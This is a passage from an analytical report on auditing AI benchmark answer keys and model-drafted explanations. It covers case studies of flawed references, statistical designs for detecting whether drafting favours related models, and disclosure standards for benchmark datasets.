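A medical benchmark gave a result between the two. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models and had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 of the answer keys. These covered 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that every model got wrong, and 60 drawn at random from those that every model got right. The auditor wasn't shown which group a question came from or how the models had answered. It could see the key from the start, but it chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer was then instructed to defend the key, and an objection stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

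The auditor objected to 136 answer keys, and 125 objections stood. On 94 of the questions that every model got wrong, at least eight models had chosen the same alternative. The objection stood for 59 of these (63%), and for 45 the second reviewer's own answer matched the models'. An objection could also mean that the question was ambiguous or out of date. Clinicians have not yet settled the cases, so a medical misconception common to all these models could have passed both reviews.

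In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) use models' unanimous disagreements with the answer key only to list questions for people to check. Three models unanimously disagreed with the key on 134 of 1,500 questions about images, counting only answers that the software could read. But when any two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance. The team also found that an early version of its own software had filled in some of the models' missing answers from the key, which hid most of the disagreements. Fixing this multiplied the number of unanimous disagreements by eleven.

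Individual cases show why a human check is necessary. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) manually checked three disputed GPQA questions and found independent evidence that the answer key was wrong for only one. That was also the only question of the three on which all seven of the study's runs had agreed against the key.

Agreement is therefore most persuasive when the models rarely share errors on similar questions and someone can show exactly where the key is wrong, as with the imported entertainment system. It is weaker evidence on difficult questions with one tempting wrong option.

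### Audits in which people checked the flags

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows that expert-written references can also have high error rates. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but held back new scores until people had reviewed the flags.

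Epoch AI released a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. So 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, needed correction or removal. Mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, so an error rate in model-drafted explanations means little until someone measures the rate in explanations written without a model's draft.

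OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, compared automated and human reviewers more directly. It covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks, in which a model has to change a piece of software so that it passes hidden tests. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each of these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, forming a view from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before reading the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

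Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. A list of key steps that penalises answering the phenytoin question by formula has much the same flaw. Other tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in only 4.1%. Some instructions left out requirements, and others were misleading. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

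Neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the audit can't show how many of those are broken. It also lacks a group of presumably sound tasks, like the 60 in *From Small to Large*, to show how readily the reviewers called a task broken. An outside audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it doesn't count tasks whose tests let bad solutions pass.

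Correcting physics benchmarks has changed scores even more. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had faculty and graduate researchers review model answers on six benchmarks. Most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong were marked that way because of faulty grading, wrong reference solutions or unclear questions. After the experts repaired or removed the flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on a benchmark of condensed-matter theory.

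An audit that reviews only answers marked wrong can't find a model's undeserved points. In the pharmacology benchmark, the related model matches 21 of the 30 wrong references. If the pharmacists reviewed only the answers that lost it points, they would examine the other nine references and miss those 21. The audit would raise the model's score further and leave its unfair advantage in place. Auditors should select questions without regard to how any model scored on them, or at least include questions where each model's answer was marked right.

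False alarms are a further reason to keep experts involved. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) discusses a project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, examined a few of the objections to papers he knew. One was to a claim that simulations matched observations, which Torrey thought was a little generous but supported by evidence, and so not an error. Durrett reports that experts could spot such false alarms quickly, but the checking still took their time.

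Repairs can also introduce new faults. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined MMLU-Pro, which made MMLU harder by adding options that a language model wrote to be wrong. Accuracy fell as intended, but some of the new options were implausible and others were also correct. An explanation rewritten after an audit therefore needs the same checks as the original draft.

### Checking explanations as well as answers

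Comparing final answers won't find the mistake about the kidneys, because someone who answers the phenytoin question blind will still get D. The auditor has to redo the reasoning. In the pharmacology benchmark, a pharmacist or an unrelated model could write the key steps from the question and reliable sources, without seeing the edited explanation. Somebody then compares the two versions claim by claim. If the liver appears in one and the kidneys in the other, a second pharmacist sees both claims, without knowing which is in the benchmark, and looks up the correct organ.

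A missing step is harder to interpret than a contradiction. The new version might include a blood test that the explanation omits, or reach D with the formula. The pharmacist has to decide whether the explanation is incomplete or there are two good ways to answer.

The audit should also include a random sample of explanations that nobody has disputed. Recall that all three models rejected the reference on 9 of the 500 questions, and that 6 of those references were wrong. The other 491 questions contain the remaining 24 errors. If the pharmacists checked 100 of these at random, they would find about 5 errors:

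estimated wrong references = 6 + 491 × 5 / 100 ≈ 31

That is close to the true figure of 30, whereas the disputed questions alone revealed 6. The estimate is imprecise, because five errors in a sample of 100 are consistent with a total of about 17 to 61. A larger sample would narrow the range, but this one is enough to show that the models' objections missed most of the errors.

Finding no errors in a small sample doesn't prove there are none. In *From Small to Large*, the auditor objected to none of the 60 questions that all 12 models had answered correctly. Even with a perfect auditor, up to about 5% of the answer keys for such questions could be wrong. An auditing model that shares the other models' mistakes could miss more errors.

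Correcting the references does not necessarily change the ranking. In that study, removing the 125 questions with confirmed objections raised every model's score by two to three points, but changed the order only by separating two models that had been tied. Checking whether the references favour particular models requires a separate test.

### Comparing related and unrelated models

The simplest tests of favouritism examine the judge. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of human-written puzzles, had three judge models grade the same answers. It compared the accuracy each judge gave to models from its own family, and to models from other families, with the average from the other two judges. It found no sign that judges favoured their own family. However, two of the three judges were Claude models, so a preference they shared would have been harder to detect.

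*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) used a similar test for short answers in English and Kiswahili. It counted how often a judge accepted an answer that the other two judges rejected, and compared this rate between models from the judge's own developer and models from other developers. It also found no meaningful preference.

Neither test would detect an advantage that comes from the references, because all the judges see the same ones.

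To test the references, developers need an unaided control set, with explanations by experts who saw no model draft. They can then compare the gap between a related and an unrelated model on the two kinds of question:

advantage from drafting = (related − unrelated on drafted questions) − (related − unrelated on unaided questions)

In the pharmacology benchmark, the related model scores 79.4% and the unrelated one 77.0%, a gap of 2.4 points. If unaided explanations were all correct, both models would score 76.4% against them, and the related model's advantage would be 2.4 − 0 = 2.4 points. If the related model were truly 3 points better, the gaps would be 5.4 and 3.0 points, and the advantage would still be 2.4, because subtracting one gap from the other removes the real difference in ability.

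The developers should assign questions to the control set at random, before anyone drafts or writes an explanation. If the pharmacists chose the easy ones for themselves, the gap between the models might differ for reasons unrelated to the drafts.

### Why 500 questions are too few

Suppose 350 of the 500 questions have drafted explanations and the other 150 have unaided ones. Each question gets a value of +1 if only the related model gets credit, −1 if only the unrelated model does, and 0 if they get the same result. The average value is the gap between the models.

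If the two models differ on 20% of the questions, the variance of the numbers is about 0.20. (Strictly, it is 0.20 minus the square of the gap, which is too small to matter.) The variance of an average is this figure divided by the number of questions, and the variances of the two gaps add up:

standard error = √(0.20 / 350 + 0.20 / 150) = √0.0019 ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points

The standard error is nearly twice the advantage the developers want to find. With an observed difference of 2.4 points, the 95% interval would run from about −6 to 11 points, so the true advantage could be large, absent or in the other direction. A test of this size would detect a real advantage of 2.4 points only about one time in twelve.

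Dividing the questions equally reduces the standard error only to 4.0 points. The developers would need about 5,400 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. A result of "no significant favouritism" from such a comparison on a 500-question benchmark is therefore very weak evidence against favouritism.

### Scoring the same answers twice

The comparison is much more precise if every question has both an edited explanation and one written unaided. Each model answers the 500 questions once, and the judge grades the same answers against both explanations. The difficulty of the questions and the chance variation in the answers are then the same for both sets of grades, so they cancel out.

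For each question, subtract the result with the unaided explanation (+1, 0 or −1) from the result with the drafted one. Most of these differences will be zero, because changing the explanation usually doesn't change which model does better. Suppose the relative verdict changes on 6% of the questions, by one point each time. The variance is then about 0.06:

standard error = √(0.06 / 500) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 points

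Six percent of 500 questions is 30. For example, the drafted version might improve the related model's relative result on 21 of these and worsen it on 9. The net gain would be 12 questions, or 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 4.5. This is barely significant by the usual standard, and a test of this size would miss a real advantage of 2.4 points about four times in ten. Reducing that to two in ten would take around 800 questions.

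The drawback is cost, since unaided explanations for all 500 questions would take 1,250 hours at the TREC assessors' pace. Using a smaller random sample is cheaper, and it still works better than keeping the two groups of questions separate:

| Design | Unaided explanations | Hours to write them | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 drafted and 150 unaided, on different questions | 150 | 375 | 4.4 points |
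| Both versions of 150 questions | 150 | 375 | 2.0 points |
| Both versions of 300 questions | 300 | 750 | 1.4 points |
| Both versions of 500 questions | 500 | 1,250 | 1.1 points |

With the same 150 unaided explanations, the paired design more than halves the standard error. It would detect an advantage of 6 points fairly reliably, but usually not an advantage of 2.4 points. Developers with a limited budget should therefore write unaided explanations for questions that also have drafts.

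The 6% is an assumption, and an inconsistent judge could push it higher. In *Puzzling-Bench*, pairs of judges disagreed on roughly 3% to 5% of verdicts. If one judge's verdicts changed that often when it graded the same answers again, the relative verdict on two models would change on about 6% to 10% of questions even with identical explanations. If it changed on 15% of questions, the standard error for 500 questions would be 1.7 points, and the test would usually miss an advantage of 2.4 points. Grading a sample of answers twice against the same explanations shows how much of the change is noise. Averaging several gradings of each answer reduces that noise.

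The developers should also decide in advance which models to compare. If they tried ten independent pairs at the usual 5% threshold, they would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The two versions of an explanation should have the same format and similar lengths, and the judge should not know which is which. Otherwise the test may measure the effect of layout rather than of drafting.

A significant result shows that the choice of explanation changed the models' relative scores. It doesn't show which version is better, because the unaided explanations may contain mistakes too. To find the cause, a pharmacist can examine the 30 or so questions where the verdict changed, without knowing which model gained. If the drafted version named the wrong organ, it needs a correction. If both versions are right but use different reasoning, the benchmark should accept both. If they differ only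 in wording, the grading instructions need to change.

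## What to disclose and how to read a disclosure

Readers depend on a benchmark's developers to disclose how they made its explanations. Readers can recompute the answers, but the finished text of an explanation doesn't show which model drafted it or whether the pharmacist thought about the question before reading the draft.

| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Drafting model and exact version | To work out which tested models are related to it |
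| Prompt | To see whether it imposed a layout or number of steps that some models match more easily |
| Whether the model saw the answer | A model that saw a wrong key may have written a fluent defence of it |
| Which fields it wrote | A model-written answer key can affect every score, while an explanation may affect only scores for reasoning |
| Editors' qualifications and time | Finding a wrong step takes knowledge of the subject and time to look things up |
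| Whether editors judged first | If they didn't, their agreement with the draft is weak evidence that it is right |
| Kinds of edits | To tell corrected errors from polished sentences |
| Catch rate | To estimate how many errors remain |
| Judge model | It may favour its own answers or those of related models |
| Related models in the ranking | Their scores are the most likely to be too high |
| Original drafts beside the final texts | To check the developers' account of the editing |

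Developers should also state whether the editors used AI themselves. An editor who asks a chatbot to improve a draft adds a second drafting model that nobody has recorded.

### RPC-Bench as a worked case

*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discloses many of these items for a benchmark that tests how well models understand research papers. The material comes from peer reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. GPT-4o split these exchanges into single comments with their replies. GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 then each rewrote every pair as a question and a reference answer. An annotator who didn't know which model had written which version chose the better one, or wrote a new one if both were inadequate.

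People checked 15,682 questions in this way. The team reports where the final texts came from:

| Source | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 29.20% | 11.99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.15% | 22.48% |
| Human annotators | 18.65% | 65.53% |

About four-fifths of the questions are therefore in a model's words, but only about a third of the reference answers are. The drafting models also had little need to invent facts, because the papers' authors had supplied the substance of each answer. This is a better starting point than having the model work out the reasoning itself.

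Readers can also learn about the four editors, who all had at least a master's degree and training in computer science. Two annotated and two reviewed. They spent five to six minutes per question, about a tenth of the time TREC assessors took to edit a list of facts, although rewriting an existing reply is a smaller job. They earned a dollar for each successfully annotated item. Paying per item encourages editors to accept a draft rather than rewrite it, so the large share of human answers is some evidence that they weren't just approving drafts.

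The ranking includes newer models from both drafting families. On a measure that combines correctness and completeness, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.9 and GLM-4.7 scored 53.0, while GPT-5 came first with 68.2. The two newer models didn't dominate the ranking, but they might have scored even lower against answers written without model drafts.

Chen and colleagues compared three candidate judges with human assessments, chose the two that agreed best, and averaged their scores. By the published agreement figures, these were GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which are also in the ranking. Averaging halves the effect of any bias GPT-5 has towards its own answers. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.6 points, so if Gemini 3 is neutral between them, GPT-5 would have to overrate its own answers by about 7 points relative to Claude's to account for the whole lead. Separate scores from each judge would show whether it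 does.

The main gap is that the meaning of "human" in the table is unclear. If annotators wrote new answers only when both drafts were inadequate, both models failed on about two-thirds of the answers. If annotators also adjusted drafts that were nearly right, some of the "human" answers may be mostly a model's text. Either way, the annotators had seen two drafts before they wrote anything, so these answers can't serve as a control set written without model help.

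The team reports no catch rate and does not separate corrections from changes of wording. It reports good agreement among annotators and among reviewers, with kappas from 0.72 to 0.85, but these cover which category a question belongs to and whether to keep it, not whether the answers are correct. The team gives dated versions of several tested models but not of the drafting models.

### What a share of edited drafts proves

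A high share of edited drafts shows that editors changed a lot of text, but not that they corrected the reasoning. AgroCoT's figure of more than 70% has this limitation, as does the 65.53% for RPC-Bench. Take a faulty draft for the phenytoin question:

> Enzymes in the kidneys break phenytoin down. At ordinary doses they already work close to their limit, so removal cannot keep pace with the larger dose, and the level rises by more than the dose did.

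One pharmacist finds this clumsy and rewrites it:

> Phenytoin leaves the body through the kidneys, which have little spare capacity even at a normal dose. If a patient takes a third more, the drug therefore accumulates, and its concentration rises out of proportion to the dose.

The first pharmacist's edit keeps only 9 of the draft's 36 words, but one of them is the wrong organ, "kidneys", so a model that makes the same mistake will still match the reference. A second pharmacist corrects the error by changing "kidneys" to "liver" and leaves the other 35 words alone. A count of edited drafts would give the two edits equal weight, and a measure of how much text changed would rank the useless edit far above the useful one.

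Suppose the pharmacists changed 350 of the 500 drafts in the pharmacology benchmark, or 70%. They corrected an error in 45, added or removed a step in 60, and changed only the wording in 245. If they had missed all 75 errors and only reworded those 45 drafts, the share of drafts changed would still be 70%, but 75 explanations would be wrong instead of 30.

Developers should therefore report the three kinds of edit separately. Somebody other than the editor should sort the edits by comparing the draft with the final text, and can check whether each edit changes any of the key steps. For example, replacing "a third" with "more than a third" changes the conclusion even though it adds only two words, while replacing "rises" with "climbs" changes nothing that a grader should care about.

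An explanation still depends on its draft even after many real corrections, because editors can miss what the draft left out. A low share of edits doesn't prove that the editors were careless, since a good draft may need few changes.

### What current rules and templates require

Datasheets and dataset cards describe a dataset for its users. A datasheet covers the dataset's purpose, composition, collection, labelling, uses and maintenance. It also has a question about whether the developers kept the raw data, which could cover the original drafts. Dataset cards on Hugging Face have sections on biases and limitations. Developers can mention a drafting model in either document, but neither has a specific question about whether editors made their own judgments before seeing the drafts, what kinds of edits they made, how many errors they caught, or which tested models are related to the drafting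 model.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks and data standards, publishes Croissant, a format that lets software read such information. The *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) added fields on responsible AI, including the annotation protocol, the annotators' demographics, the software used for annotation and the number of human labels per item. The number of labels can mislead if everyone started from the same suggestions, as in the New York experiment.

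In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced Croissant 1.1, which records a dataset's origins in a form that software can act on. If developers entered the drafting model there, a leaderboard could automatically flag results for that model and its known relatives, although it would miss any relationships that nobody had recorded.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires some of this information. Every dataset submission must include the responsible-AI fields in its Croissant file (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). Under the hosting rules, NeurIPS may reject a submission that leaves them out.

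NeurIPS's official form, the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, requires authors to answer yes or no on whether their dataset contains synthetic data. Those who answer yes are only "encouraged" to describe how they produced it. Yes is the safer answer for explanations that a model drafted and a person edited, because the form counts "any synthetically generated content", including mixtures with real data. Some authors might still answer no in such cases.

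Another required field covers how people and models collected, processed and annotated the data. Its instructions are the closest match to the table at the start of this section. Authors should name the model, its version and the prompting strategy. If a model made the first labels and people reviewed them, authors should describe that interaction, because it affects the quality and bias of the result. They should also report figures on how closely synthetic data resembles real data. For edited explanations, a comparison with a control set written without a model's help would be a sensible source for these figures.

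An automated report shows reviewers whether the fields are present, and NeurIPS instructs them to judge the content themselves. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS also expects authors to document any "important, original, or non-standard" use of language models in their methods, but not routine help with grammar or spelling. Drafting the text that a judge model will use as a reference is clearly not routine help.

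*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for whether a benchmark measures what its developers claim. The checklist is based on 29 experts' review of 445 benchmarks. Language models had generated data for 31.2% of the benchmarks, but the most closely related item on the checklist is a general instruction to verify all task items, especially automatically generated ones. Other items cover the demographics of human raters, the reasons for choosing a metric, and whether the benchmark has enough questions for reliable comparisons. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks included statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

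| Item | Croissant fields (2024) | NeurIPS rules and form (2026) | Checklist by Bean and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting model and version | Partly | Yes | No |
| Prompt | Partly | Yes | No |
| Whether the model saw the answer | No | No | No |
| Which fields it wrote | Partly | Partly | No |
| Editors' qualifications and time | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Whether editors judged first | No | Partly | No |
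| Kinds of edits | No | No | No |
| Catch rate | No | No | No |
| Judge model | No | Partly | Partly |
| Related models in the ranking | No | No | No |
| Original drafts | No | No | No |

"Partly" means that a broader question could cover the item, but a complete answer could still leave it out. For example, the NeurIPS form covers editors' affiliations, languages and location, but not how long they spent on each explanation. A benchmark could meet the requirements in all three columns without giving readers any way to estimate how many errors remain.

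### BenchRisk

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) fills one of these gaps with BenchRisk, a system that adapts NIST guidance on information security. That guidance requires a risk assessor to state an assessment's purpose, scope, assumptions, sources and method, but these general headings don't cover the details of drafting and editing.

BenchRisk lists 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 measures against them. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1, and its likelihood starts at 1:

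risk = severity × likelihood

A benchmark earns points for reducing the risk. If a failure has a severity of 0.8 and a measure makes it 70% less likely, the risk falls from 0.80 to 0.24, so the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

Failure 3 on the list is the use of language models to write test prompts. The most effective of the eight measures against it is for the benchmark's creators to write every prompt themselves, without models, vendors or anonymous crowdworkers. Another is to compare models that may have gained an advantage from the writing process with models that had no part in it, and to drop the generated items if the comparison reveals an unfair advantage. This comparison covers related models in the ranking, which the other templates omit.

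Both measures concern prompts rather than explanations, and neither covers the editors' qualifications, the order of their work, the kinds of edits or the catch rate. As worded, the second measure also sets no minimum number of questions, and a comparison on 500 questions can easily miss a real advantage. A disclosure that reports "no unfair advantage found" should therefore include the number of questions and the margin of error.

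BenchRisk also gives credit for keeping the reference answers secret, so that model developers can't build them into their models. This secrecy conflicts with releasing the original drafts beside the final texts. NeurIPS, by contrast, requires authors to make their datasets public if their paper is accepted. Developers of a secret benchmark could compromise by publishing both versions for a random sample of questions and then retiring those questions from the test.

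Publishing even a sample would be valuable, because readers otherwise have only the developers' word. McGregor and colleagues accept developers' statements about their own practices without requiring evidence. Outside assessments can also be unreliable. Five reviewers who separately scored one benchmark from public documents agreed only moderately (kappa 0.53), partly because some of the judgements were subjective.

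### Using a disclosure to read a ranking

The most useful number in a disclosure is an estimate of how many references are still wrong. By the formula for measured scores, wrong references can put one model ahead of another by at most r, the residual error rate. A model that leads by more than r must also have done better on the questions with sound references. With 30 wrong explanations out of 500, r is 6 points, well above the related model's 2.4-point lead over the equally good unrelated one. This rule doesn't account for chance or for a judge's preference for certain styles.

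*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. In each pair, an automated process has inserted a flaw into one design. Graduate-level validators checked a sample, from which the paper estimates that 86% of the items are valid, with a 95% interval from 81% to 91%. The two best models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, are about a point apart, so if 14% of the items are faulty, those items alone could decide which model comes first.

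For the pharmacology benchmark, a disclosure covering all eleven items could fit in one paragraph:

> Model A (3 March 2026 version) drafted all 500 explanations. Pharmacists wrote the questions and answer key. The model received the key only when redrafting explanations that had reached a different answer. Licensed pharmacists spent 15 minutes answering each question before opening the draft, then about an hour editing it, and used no AI. They changed 350 drafts, correcting errors in 45, adding or removing steps in 60, and changing only the wording in 245. They caught 24 of 40 planted errors (60%), so about 30 explanations are probably still wrong (95% interval: 16 to 56). Model B, from another developer, grades the answers. The ranking includes one model related to Model A, marked with an asterisk. The release contains the prompts, original drafts and final texts.
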